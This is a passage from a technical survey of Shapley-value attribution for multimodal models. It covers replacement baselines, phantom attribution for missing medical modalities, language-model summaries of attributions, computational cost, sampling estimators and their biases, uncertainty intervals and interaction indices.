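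In a whole-modality game, the replacement picture is real, and only its pairing with the text is unnatural. In a token-level game, the researcher inserts patches of other pictures into the original. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows five such mixtures for a handwritten digit, and none looks like anything a person would write.

A replacement picture, unlike a blank one, also adds evidence of its own. Amit and colleagues therefore separate tests that delete a modality from tests that contradict it. The choice between them can change which modality has the larger Shapley value. In the example of four runs in the first section, the model's confidence was 0.50 with the text alone. Suppose that using pictures from other examples, many of which show something incompatible with the answer, lowers this to 0.20 while the other three payoffs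 stay the same. The image's Shapley value then rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and the text's falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

The result also depends on which examples the replacements come from. A picture from an example with the same correct answer may still support that answer, while one from an example with a different answer counts against it. These effects can cancel when the swap is random, so Hu and colleagues propose measuring them separately, as in-class and out-class perceptual scores.

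When several modalities are missing, the researcher must also decide whether to draw all their replacements from one example or each from a separate one. Sundararajan and Najmi give a case in which a model multiplies two inputs that are always equal, both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. The average output is 0.50 if both replacements come from one example and 0.25 if they are drawn separately. For an example with an output of 1, the Shapley values therefore divide a total of 0.50 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

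### Inputs that fit what remains

Conditional replacement draws the missing input only from those that could accompany the remaining ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

For the question "What colour is the bus?", marginal replacement might supply a picture of a kitchen or a beach. Conditional replacement supplies pictures that someone might ask this question about, mostly of buses in various colours. The payoff is then the model's expected output given only the question.

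The argument for conditional replacement comes from probability theory. If the model outputs the probability of an answer given the picture and the question, then the probability given the question alone is the average of that output over all possible pictures, each weighted by how likely it is to come with that question. Covert and colleagues argue that conditional replacement is the only method consistent with the axioms of probability, and that several of the others approximate it.

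Nobody knows how likely each picture is, given a question. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that researchers typically have to approximate such distributions even for tabular data, which is much simpler than images.

The dataset itself is a poor choice of distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an example whose feature values all occur nowhere else in the data. Once the researcher fixes any one feature, the only matching example is the original, so whichever feature joins first receives all the credit. Averaging over the orders therefore gives every feature the same value, whatever the model does. No two patients have exactly the same scan or written report, so in a model that uses these two modalities, each would always get 50% of the credit.

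One remedy is to accept approximate matches, but the result then depends on how close a match has to be. Frye and colleagues offer two alternatives. The first trains a generative model to produce the missing inputs from the remaining ones. The second trains a network to predict the coalition's payoff directly, which they found more stable but less flexible. With either method, errors in the added model become errors in the explanation.

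### When two modalities carry the same information

The choice between marginal and conditional replacement matters most when the inputs are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate this with two inputs that are always equal and a model that ignores one of them. In a medical version, the inputs are a scan and a written report that always agrees with it, and half of the patients have a lesion. The model ignores the report and outputs 1 if the scan shows a lesion and 0 otherwise.

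The table below gives the payoffs and Shapley values for a patient with a lesion. The column for blanks assumes that the model outputs 0 for a blank scan.

| | Blank inputs | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff with neither input | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Payoff with the scan alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff with the report alone | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Payoff with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
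| **Shapley value of the scan** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Shapley value of the report** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Conditional replacement gives the report half of the credit even though the model ignores it. This happens because the report mentions a lesion, so the method replaces a removed scan only with scans that show lesions. If the report agreed with the scan for only 90% of patients, it would still receive 0.20 of the total credit of 0.50.

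This doesn't violate the null-player axiom because, as Janzing and colleagues point out, adding the report changes the payoff even though the model ignores the report.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts diabetes progression, using data from 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten variables, yet conditional replacement gave them credit. They warn that this could mislead a fairness audit, because the explanation may still credit a variable that the model must not use and doesn't.

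Marginal replacement avoids this problem, but only by running the model on scans and reports that contradict each other. Such pairs never occur in the data. Suppose the model is correct for every real patient, outputs a when the scan shows a lesion that the report denies, and outputs b when the report describes a lesion that the scan doesn't show. For a patient with a lesion, the scan's marginal Shapley value is

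$$\phi_{\text{scan}} = 0.25 + 0.25\,(a - b)$$

The scan's value is 0.50 for a model that uses only the scan (a = 1, b = 0) and 0 for a model that uses only the report (a = 0, b = 1). Conditional replacement assigns the scan 0.25 for both models, because they give identical outputs for every real patient. We can tell which input a model uses only from the contradictory pairs. But training doesn't directly fix a and b, so in a neural network their values may be partly accidental.

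### Experiments on each side

Frye and colleagues argue that marginal values can conceal a bias. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal value for sex was zero. Conditional values were similar for both networks. The marginal value is correct in that the new network no longer responded to the entry for sex, but it misleads anyone who wants to know whether men and women still get different predictions, because other entries can reveal a person's sex.

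A second experiment used generated data with 20 features and a small number of outliers. In ordinary examples, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, but in outliers the first five took the opposite value. A good explanation of an outlier should therefore give those five features the highest scores. Marginal replacement failed to do this for about a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement did worse because it mixes two examples, which often produces an outlier even when neither example is one.

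Janzing and colleagues report the opposite result. They used linear models, for which they define an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal values were close to this standard on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, while conditional values had larger errors.

The design of each experiment favours one kind of method. For a linear model, the standard that Janzing and colleagues chose is exactly the quantity that marginal replacement estimates. In the experiment with outliers, the model has to detect broken correlations, so a method that itself breaks correlations is bound to do badly.

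In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten inputs and calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional values of the original model. Conditional values thus indicate how informative each input is about the outcome, at least when the model is good, but not which of two equally informative inputs the model uses.

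Researchers still disagree about which method should be the default. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement but used marginal replacement as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think that marginal replacement was the right method and that attempts to "improve" it are a mistake. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, warns that marginal values are misleading when features are highly dependent. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also favours conditional values, arguing that the alternatives put too much weight on the model's formula and too little on the statistics of the data.

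The term "interventional" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. Janzing and colleagues use it for marginal replacement, because the researcher intervenes on the model's inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a baseline that follows the causal relations between the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) develops this second idea into a separate method.

Conditional replacement seems the wrong choice for detecting unimodal collapse. If the scan and the report always agree, the scan would still get half of the credit when the model ignores it and copies the report. Marginal replacement or a fixed baseline can reveal the collapse, provided the model's behaviour on unnatural inputs is not too erratic. Conditional replacement suits a different question, such as which medical tests carry information about a disease.

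### Medical tests that the patient never had

So far, the researcher has removed inputs that were available. In a hospital, some are missing from the start, because a brain scan is expensive or the patient has refused a lumbar puncture. The model then needs a stand-in for the missing test before anyone explains its prediction. Firuz Kamalov's *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* measures how much credit these stand-ins receive, which is the "phantom attribution" from the first section.

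The study uses complete records from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The model predicts this outcome from six modalities: MRI, amyloid PET (a scan for protein deposits in the brain), cerebrospinal fluid, a genetic risk factor, cognitive tests and demographic data. Kamalov kept the cognitive and demographic data and masked the other four modalities in all 15 possible combinations.

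He compared five ways to handle a missing modality:

- Mean imputation fills in the average of each feature.
- Multiple imputation predicts plausible values from the modalities that are present and averages the results of 20 draws.
- The indicator strategy fills in averages and adds a flag that marks the modality as missing.
- The placeholder strategy uses a special token that the model learned in training.
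- The dropout strategy leaves the modality's token out of the sequence.

With six players there are only 64 coalitions, so he could calculate the Shapley values exactly. The phantom attribution is the share of absolute credit that goes to the set M of missing modalities:

$$\text{PAM} = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} |\phi_k|}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} |\phi_k|}$$

A modality outside a coalition also needs a baseline. Kamalov tried two, an average input and a background sample of real participants, and averaged the model's output over the sample.

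| Strategy for missing modalities | Phantom attribution, average input as baseline | Phantom attribution, background sample as baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean imputation | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Indicator | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Placeholder token | 0.197 | 0.135 |
| Dropout | 0.190 | 0.131 |

With the background sample, the missing modalities received 12% to 23% of the credit. The share grew with the number of missing modalities, from 5–10% with one missing to 28–45% with all four missing. Amyloid PET received the most credit and the genetic factor the least. Kamalov had expected the placeholder and dropout strategies to give missing modalities little or no credit, but they did no better than the simple flag. The strategies predicted about equally well, so there is little reason, on accuracy, to prefer one that produces more phantom attribution.

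The score of 0.000 for mean imputation is an artefact. When a missing PET scan joins a coalition, its stand-in replaces the baseline. Under mean imputation, both are the average PET reading, so the model's input doesn't change and the Shapley value is zero for any model.

When the model's output is averaged over a background sample, adding a missing PET scan that has been filled in with the average reading can still change the output. Suppose the output is 0.60 for participants with high amyloid readings and 0.20 for those with low readings, and that there are equally many of each. The average output is 0.40. If the output at the average reading is 0.30, adding the filled-in scan lowers the output by 0.10. In a linear model, the output at the average reading would also be 0.40, so adding the scan would change nothing.

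A phantom attribution is a correctly calculated Shapley value, because the model's output did depend on the stand-in. But it is a mistake to interpret that value as the effect of the patient's own amyloid level, which nobody measured.

Kamalov adds that some of this credit may be legitimate, because a missing test can be informative. Whether a participant had a PET scan depended on the phase of the study, the site and the participant's consent. That explanation does not fit the main experiment very well. He trained the placeholder and dropout models on people with complete records and removed modalities at random, so absence should have carried little information about the outcome. He acknowledges that he cannot separate the two sources of credit with his data.

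The paper is also unclear about which baseline it used for modalities outside a coalition. In one place, it gives the strategy's own stand-in. Taken literally, this would make the phantom attribution zero for the placeholder and dropout strategies as well, so the published numbers presumably come from the two baselines in the table. Another limitation is that the people in the sample agreed to every test, and may differ from ordinary patients at a memory clinic.

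### From phantom attribution to written explanations

Some systems pass the table of Shapley values to a language model that turns it into prose, so doctors may never see the table itself. Kamalov had four models write short summaries for a doctor: three versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the proprietary Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model received the prediction, the Shapley values and a list of the modalities that were present. The experiment covered 40 of the participants and produced 51,200 summaries.

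The models received four kinds of instructions. The first did not mention that anything was missing, the second named the missing modalities, and the third supplied a template with a field for them. The fourth added to the template an automatic check that returned failed claims to the model for correction.

| Narrator and instructions | Missing modalities acknowledged | Claims citing a missing modality as evidence | Correct claims about the value of a missing test |
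| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, nothing said about missing data | 48% | 2.06% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5, missing modalities named | 88% | 0.09% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, template | 85% | 0.16% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5, template and check | 84% | 0.23% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, nothing said about missing data | 90% | 0.97% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, missing modalities named | 88% | 0.01% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, template | 95% | 0.14% | 82% |
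| Claude Sonnet 5.5, template and check | 95% | 0.00% | 99.9% |

The rate of 2.06% looks small because it is a share of all claims that name a modality. Two other language models judged a sample of the summaries and found that 17.5% of those Qwen2.5 wrote under the first instructions cited missing modalities as evidence. This figure excludes statements about whether the patient should have the missing test. The largest Qwen2.5 model cited missing modalities more often than the smallest because its summaries were more specific and named more modalities.

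According to the abstract, each unit of phantom attribution doubled the odds of such a claim. A unit is the whole range from 0 to 1, so going from the best strategy in the table (0.117) to the worst (0.226) would raise the odds by only about 8%. Each additional missing modality multiplied the odds by 2.37. Naming the missing modalities in the instructions divided the odds by about 23, which makes it a much more effective remedy than changing the strategy.

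The number of summaries makes the evidence of their quality look stronger than it is. Kamalov planned to have two people annotate 200 summaries and two physicians rate 50, but this did not happen. He relied mainly on language models as judges, and one physician confirmed 50 annotations that a language model had drafted. The automatic check also missed most errors about whether a modality raised or lowered the risk. Results for masked data were similar to those for 60 other participants, whose tests were actually missing.

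Naming what was missing also led to false reports of missing modalities. The Qwen2.5 models made this error in 3% of the summaries of complete records, but never with the template, where they could enter "none".

The statements about further tests may affect a patient the most. Kamalov could check them by restoring the masked data and testing whether the predicted risk changed by at least 0.10. In 71% of its statements about further tests, Qwen2.5 predicted that the missing test would change the assessment, but restoring the test changed the predicted risk by at least 0.10 in only 26% of the cases covered by the full set of these statements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 erred in the other direction, usually predicting that the test would make no difference.

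Some summaries justified these claims with the phantom attribution, for example by stating that a PET scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small. That number describes the stand-in, so it doesn't indicate how a real scan would change the prediction. In the last row, the check tested each of Claude Sonnet 5.5's claims against the restored data and sent the wrong ones back, so its near-perfect accuracy doesn't mean that it had learned to judge the effect of a real scan. If a patient has never had the scan, there is no data to restore, and a developer would have to run the model on hypothetical results instead.

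## What does the calculation cost, and how accurate are the approximations?

Calculating an exact Shapley value requires the payoff of every coalition. Each player is either in a coalition or out of it, so n players can form 2ⁿ coalitions, and every additional player doubles the number of model runs.

| Players | Coalitions |
| --- | --- |
| 2 modalities | 4 |
| 3 modalities | 8 |
| 6 modalities | 64 |
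| 10 modalities | 1,024 |
| 40 tokens | about 1.1 trillion |
| 180 video frames | about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ |

One set of runs is enough for all the players, because their values depend on the same payoffs. Even so, running ALBEF on every coalition of 40 tokens would take about 860 years at Parcalabescu and Frank's speed of about 2 seconds for 81 runs. Researchers therefore usually calculate Shapley values exactly for whole-modality games and estimate them for token-level games.

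A whole-modality game can still require a lot of computation if each payoff does. *ShapKO* (Nizam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values while training medical models. It hides the most influential modalities more often, so that the model learns to predict without them. The payoff is predictive performance on the validation data, so each coalition requires a pass through all of it. With four modalities, every update of the values takes 16 passes. Nizam and colleagues suggest sampling coalitions to reduce the computation, although with only 16 coalitions this wouldn't save much.

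Marginal replacement also multiplies the number of model runs. Averaging over 100 replacement examples means that 64 coalitions require up to 6,400 runs. Training a separate model for every subset takes even more computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* does this for handwritten digits divided into nine patches, which have 512 subsets, and limits the computation by training each network for a single pass through the data.

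### When exact calculation is feasible

Some models have a structure that lets us calculate Shapley values without going through all the coalitions. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when the features are independent, calculating Shapley values is about as hard as calculating the model's average output. If either can be done in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), so can the other.

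Under the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average.

The other direction uses the fact that Shapley's formula weights a coalition only by its size. Suppose that each feature keeps its own value with probability q and otherwise takes a random one. The model's average output is then

$$E_q = \sum_{k=0}^{n} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}\, V_k$$

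where V_k is the total payoff of all coalitions of size k. Calculating this average for n + 1 different values of q gives n + 1 equations, and solving them gives all the totals. To find the Shapley value of one feature, the researcher does this for the other features twice, once with that feature fixed at its own value and once with it drawn at random.

For linear regression, the average output is easy to compute because it equals the model's output when every feature is set to its average. For a decision tree, it is found by multiplying each branch's output by the branch's probability and adding the results. But for logistic regression, which puts a linear sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the average output is #P-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are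 easy to check, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. The computation is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, because a single such unit is a logistic regression.

For a logistic regression, the calculation becomes easy again if the payoff is the expected log-odds instead of the expected probability, because the log-odds are a linear function of the inputs.

When features are not independent, computing Shapley values with conditional replacement is hard even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this for a model that outputs one of its features. The computation is still hard when the data distribution is a finite dataset, even though one pass through the data is enough to compute the model's average output.

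Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the analysis to fixed baselines and marginal replacement.

| Model | Fixed baseline or marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that predict a number | Polynomial time | Hard unless the features are independent |
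| Tree ensembles that classify by voting | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid or ReLU units | Hard | Hard |

So replacing missing inputs with zeros or black pixels, the simplest option, doesn't make the problem easy for a neural network.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk and Bassan, 2025) shows that Shapley values can be calculated exactly and efficiently for binarized neural networks, whose numbers can take only two values, if the network's width stays fixed. The calculation remains hard if only the depth is fixed. Current multimodal models are neither binarized nor narrow, so this result is of little help for them.

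All these results concern exact values in the worst case, as the number of features grows, and they rely on the standard assumption that such problems have no fast solution. They don't show that Shapley values are hard to compute for a game with two or six players, and they don't rule out good approximations. If the payoff is a probability, for example, random sampling can estimate a Shapley value to within 0.01 with high confidence, and the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how complicated the model is.

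### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all joining orders, so a researcher can estimate it from a random sample of them:

1. Put the players in a random order.
2. Run the model with every player removed, then restore the players one at a time in that order, running the model after each.
3. Credit each player with the change in the payoff when it joined.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each player's credits.

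All orders share the runs for the empty and full coalitions, so each new order requires n − 1 more runs. *Dr. SHAP-AV* uses this estimator and correctly describes it as unbiased, because its average over many repetitions is the true Shapley value.

The standard error of the estimate is σ/√M, where M is the number of orders and σ is the standard deviation of the player's credit across orders. If a token's credit has a standard deviation of 0.10, then 100 orders give a standard error of 0.01. Halving the error takes 400 orders, which for 40 tokens raises the number of runs from 3,902 to 15,602.

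The credits in each order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the averaged estimates do too, however few orders the researcher uses. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual estimates are accurate.

### Paired permutations

Following each random order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. In the example of four runs from the first section, the image adds 0.20 if it joins first and 0.40 if it joins second. A single random order gives one of these two values, and averaging it with its reverse always gives the correct 0.30.

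If players interact only in pairs, averaging over one order and its reverse gives their exact Shapley values, however many players there are. Each of a player's partners joins before it in one order and after it in the other, so the player receives exactly half of every interaction. For 40 tokens, this takes 80 runs.

When three or more players interact, one pair of orders, an order and its reverse, is no longer enough. In the earlier model that needs one image token and both text tokens, the last token to join gets all the credit. Averaging over one pair therefore gives 1/2 to each of the tokens at the two ends and nothing to the one in the middle. The text's share is 100% if the image token is in the middle and 50% otherwise. Getting the correct share of 67% requires averaging over many pairs.

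### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP obtains the same values by weighted linear regression. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits SHAP's additive formula from the first section to their payoffs. A coalition of s players has the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the regression must match those two payoffs exactly. In the example of four runs, this fixes the constant at 0.10 and makes the two values add up to 0.80. The image alone raises the payoff by 0.20 and the text alone by 0.40, which leaves 0.20 of the 0.80. The image-only and text-only coalitions have the same weight, so the best fit divides the remainder equally and gives the Shapley values, 0.30 for the image and 0.50 for the text.

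Very small and very large coalitions have the largest weights, because they come closest to isolating the effect of a single player. With 40 tokens, the 80 coalitions that contain or lack exactly one token make up about 24% of the total finite weight.

The regression gives an exact result if it includes every coalition. If it uses only a sample, the result is an approximation, which Marzouk and colleagues describe as lacking formal guarantees. When the model ignores a token, permutation sampling always gives that token exactly zero, because adding it never changes the payoff. KernelSHAP may give it a small nonzero value, because the regression approximates interactions among the other tokens with a sum of individual token values, and in a small sample it can attribute part of the resulting error to the ignored token.

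### Learned estimators

Both methods repeat their calculation for every example. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second neural network to predict the Shapley values directly from the input. Training samples examples and coalitions and adjusts the second network to reduce KernelSHAP's regression error, which does not require knowing the correct Shapley values. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the second network.

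Training a second network to estimate the credits moves most of the computation to the training stage, so it makes sense for a hospital that wants to explain every prediction of one model. It suits a study that compares six models on a few hundred questions each less well, because the network is specific to one model, one baseline and one definition of the players. The network's errors are also harder to detect, because it may be wrong about an unusual input without any sign of it. With permutation sampling, the spread of the credits shows how uncertain an estimate is, and more runs reduce the error.

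The simplest way to reduce the number of model runs is to define fewer players. Pollard and Wray chose whole frames and words as players partly for this reason. If only the modality totals matter, treating each modality as one player gives them exactly in four runs for two modalities, though these totals are not the same quantities as token-level shares.

### How many runs researchers use

Parcalabescu and Frank sampled 2p + 1 coalitions for p tokens, which is 81 for an average input of about 40 tokens. In 2022, on one Titan X graphics card, analysing an image and its caption took about 2 seconds with ALBEF, 3 with CLIP and 15 with LXMERT, which had to extract the image's features again for every masked version. Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many coalitions for the individual examples they discuss in detail.

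*Dr. SHAP-AV* used 2,000 coalitions and Pollard and Wray used 5,000. These numbers are much larger, but the inputs are longer too. The last column of the table shows how many complete joining orders each number of coalitions would cover.

| Study | Example of an input | Players | Runs | Complete orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Average picture and caption | 40 | 81 | 2 |
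| *Dr. SHAP-AV* | Four-second clip, Whisper-Flamingo | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Pollard and Wray | Average EgoSchema question with 180 frames, VideoLLaMA3 | about 313 | 5,000 | 16 |

These equivalents are only for comparison, because the studies may not have used their runs for complete orders. Parcalabescu and Frank say only that they sampled coalitions at random. *Dr. SHAP-AV* uses M for the number of permutations in its formula but sets "the number of sampled coalitions" to M = 2,000. If 2,000 is the number of permutations, the clip in the table would need about 398,000 runs.

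With ten orders, the standard error of a token's value is about a third of the standard deviation of its credit, which is a wide margin for an individual word or frame. The sum of the signed values over a modality may be more accurate, because errors in different tokens' values can cancel.

Pollard and Wray chose the number of iterations by experiment. Using FrozenBiLM and the longest question in their EgoSchema sample, they estimated the Shapley values with different numbers of iterations and measured the mean squared error against the values from 10,000 iterations. They chose 5,000 because the error curve had begun to flatten by that point.

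That is weak evidence that 5,000 iterations are enough. Mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, so the curve flattens even if the error is still large. The reference values were also estimates, and if their 10,000 iterations included the first 5,000, the measured error would be only about half the real one. In addition, the researchers ran the test on a model that receives 10 frames but applied the result to models that receive up to 180.

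The computing time required explains why the experiments didn't use more questions. They ran six models on 50 questions from EgoSchema and 60 from each of three other datasets, which makes 1,380 combinations of question and model. All the paper's experiments together took about 7,200 GPU hours, or at most about five GPU hours per combination.

### Why the errors do not average out

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that a small number of coalitions is enough for scores over a whole dataset, because the fluctuations average out. This is true of signed Shapley values, since each estimate is roughly as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors largely cancel over 1,500 examples.

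But MM-SHAP adds up absolute values, and taking an absolute value turns errors in both directions into positive numbers. Suppose that a picture has 100 patches, each with a true Shapley value of zero, and that the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average absolute value of such an error is

$$\mathbb{E}|\varepsilon| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

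which is 0.008 per patch. The 100 patches therefore have a total magnitude of about 0.80, although the correct total is zero. If the text has a true magnitude of 0.80 and the researcher measures it accurately, the image's share comes out at 50% instead of 0%. Averaging over more examples doesn't help, because the same false magnitude appears in each of them. More runs per example do help, but slowly, since four times as many runs only halve it. (These figures are a derivation from the normal distribution, not measurements from any of the studies.)

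The bias mostly affects tokens whose values are small compared with the errors in their estimates. The average estimated magnitude is about 0.0117 for a token with a true value of 0.01, and about 0.0202 for one with a true value of 0.02.

With permutation sampling, tokens that the model ignores always receive exactly zero, so the false magnitude comes from tokens whose effects cancel. For example, a patch may raise the payoff by 0.10 when it joins before a certain word and lower it by 0.10 when it joins after. Its Shapley value is zero, but its credit in a single order has a standard deviation of 0.10, so averaging over 100 independent orders gives the standard error of 0.01 assumed above. Pairing each order with its reverse would give this patch exactly zero. Pairing therefore removes the bias from interactions between two players, but not the bias from interactions among larger groups.

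The amount of credit such a patch receives depends on the number of runs, so a researcher who used more runs would report a smaller contribution for the same patch in the same model. The patch arguably deserves some credit, because it does affect the output and MM-SHAP is meant to detect active tokens.

If the errors are similar for all tokens, they pull each modality's share towards its fraction of the players. Suppose the true magnitudes are 0.60 for the text and 0.20 for the image, giving the text a 75% share. If errors add 0.40 to each, the text's share falls to 1.00/1.60, or about 63%. Parcalabescu and Frank match the number of patches to the number of text tokens, so such errors would pull the shares towards 50% and may make a model look more balanced than it is.

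In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, the estimates in the matrix are unbiased, but A-SHAP is biased because it takes the absolute value of each entry before adding. Long videos are probably the most affected by this bias, because a small overestimate per frame adds up over many frames. Parcalabescu and Frank's 2024 method averages over the output tokens before taking absolute values, so some of the errors can cancel.

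A researcher can check the size of the bias without knowing the true values by dividing the sampled orders into two independent halves. The researcher takes only the sign of each token's value from one half and multiplies it by the estimate from the other. A token with a true value of zero then adds nothing on average, because the sign is unrelated to the error in the other half. This method tends to underestimate small values, while the usual method overestimates them, so on average the true total lies between the two results. If the two results are far apart, there were too few runs.

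### Uncertainty intervals

An approximate 95% interval for one token's signed value is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For example, an estimate of 0.012 with a standard error of 0.005 has an interval from about 0.002 to 0.022. These intervals are easy to add to permutation sampling, because the standard error can be calculated from the credits the token already received in the sampled orders.

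A researcher could estimate the uncertainty in a modality share by resampling the orders many times, recalculating the share each time and reporting the range. But every recalculation would include the bias from taking absolute values, so the range might be narrow and still centred on the wrong value.

Exact whole-modality values have no sampling error of this kind, but they may still change with a different set of patients or a newly trained model. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* addresses this source of uncertainty. Its payoff is the reduction in prediction error compared with a model that uses no modality. To calculate it, one needs the correct answer, which nobody has for a new patient. The method therefore predicts a range for the patient's Shapley values:

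1. Divide the data into a training half and a calibration half.
2. On the training half, fit a separate model for every subset of the modalities.
3. For each person in the calibration half, calculate the exact Shapley value of every modality.
4. Fit a regression that predicts low and high quantiles of those values from a person's characteristics.
5. For a new person, report the range between the two predicted quantiles.

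The last two steps adapt conformal inference, which uses errors on held-out data to set the width of an interval. An ordinary conformal interval with 90% coverage contains the right value for 90% of people overall, which could mean 95% of women and 85% of men. The conditional version is designed to give the stated coverage within such groups too, but the coverage it guarantees is lower by an amount that depends on how strongly the regression smooths the data.

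Tests of the method used generated data with ten modalities, the digits with nine patches, and data from 557 participants in an Alzheimer's study with three kinds of brain measurement. The published results mostly concern a related use of the intervals, choosing a few modalities for each person. Accuracy on the digits remained high even when the method chose a single patch for each image. That is good evidence that the rankings are useful, but it doesn't test whether the intervals contain the right values as often as they should.

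The paper also reports p-values for the importance of each modality in different groups. For predicting a cognitive score, MRI has a p-value of 0.0002 among women and 1.00 among men. The test is one-sided, so a p-value of 1.00 means that the average predicted Shapley value was well below zero, as if adding the MRI data had made the predictions for men worse, rather than that MRI had no effect. The p-values are also probably too extreme, because the test treats the regression's predictions for different people as independent observations. These predictions all come from one fitted regression, so an error in it affects them all.

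Conformal Shapley intervals describe models trained separately on each subset, so they don't directly apply to a single multimodal model run with inputs removed. They also don't include error from sampling coalitions, because the method evaluates every subset. With 40 tokens as players, a researcher would have to sample coalitions and widen the intervals to account for the sampling error.

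## What does a single share per modality leave out when modalities interact?

Models that behave very differently can all have a 50% share for each modality. The table shows three such models, and in each the image and the text both have a Shapley value of 0.5.

| How the model uses its inputs | Payoff with neither | Image alone | Text alone | Both | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
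| It needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Their effects add | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

If the image is missing, the payoff falls to 0 for the model that needs both inputs and to 0.5 for the model that adds their effects, but it stays at 1 for the model that needs only one. A developer can predict which of these will happen from the interaction but not from the Shapley values.

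Each input has a separate effect, a for the image and b for the text:

$$a = v(\text{image}) - v(\varnothing), \qquad b = v(\text{text}) - v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction I has the same formula as SHAPE's cooperation score, v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(∅). The sum a + b + I equals v(both) − v(∅), the whole change in the payoff. The image adds a if it joins first and a + I if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, a + I/2. The text's is b + I/2, so each modality receives half of the interaction.

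In the four-run example from the first section, the separate effects are 0.20 for the image and 0.40 for the text, and the interaction is 0.20. Adding half the interaction to each effect gives Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.50.

An equal split is reasonable because neither input can produce the interaction alone. But the two Shapley values are not enough to recover a, b and I. A researcher who has run all four coalitions can already report these three numbers separately.

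### More than two modalities

With three modalities, the interaction between text and image may depend on whether the model also has the audio. For a coalition S that contains neither player i nor player j, their interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index are both averages of this quantity over all such coalitions, but they use different weights:

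$$I^{\text{Shapley}}_{ij} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S), \qquad I^{\text{Taylor}}_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{S} \frac{\Delta_{ij}(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The Shapley interaction index treats i and j as a single player that joins in a random order with the others, and S is the set of players that joined earlier. In the Shapley–Taylor index, i and j join separately, and S is the set of players that joined before both. For text and image, the Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to the cases with and without audio, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives 2/3 to the case without audio and 1/3 to the case with it.

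Suppose a model's payoff is 1 when it has text, image and audio together, and 0 otherwise. Text and image then have an interaction of 0 without the audio and 1 with it. The Shapley interaction index is 1/2 for each of the three pairs, for a total of 1.5, which is more than the whole payoff. The Shapley–Taylor index is 1/3 for each pair, for a total of 1.

To make the effects add up to the total with the Shapley interaction index, researchers define a modality's separate effect as its Shapley value minus half of each of its interactions. Here that gives 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6 for every modality, although no modality changes the output on its own. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids this by defining the separate effect as the payoff with that modality alone minus the payoff with none, which is zero here. This makes it easier to interpret when dividing up a total. With two modalities, both indices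 equal I and give the same separate effects.

### InterSHAP

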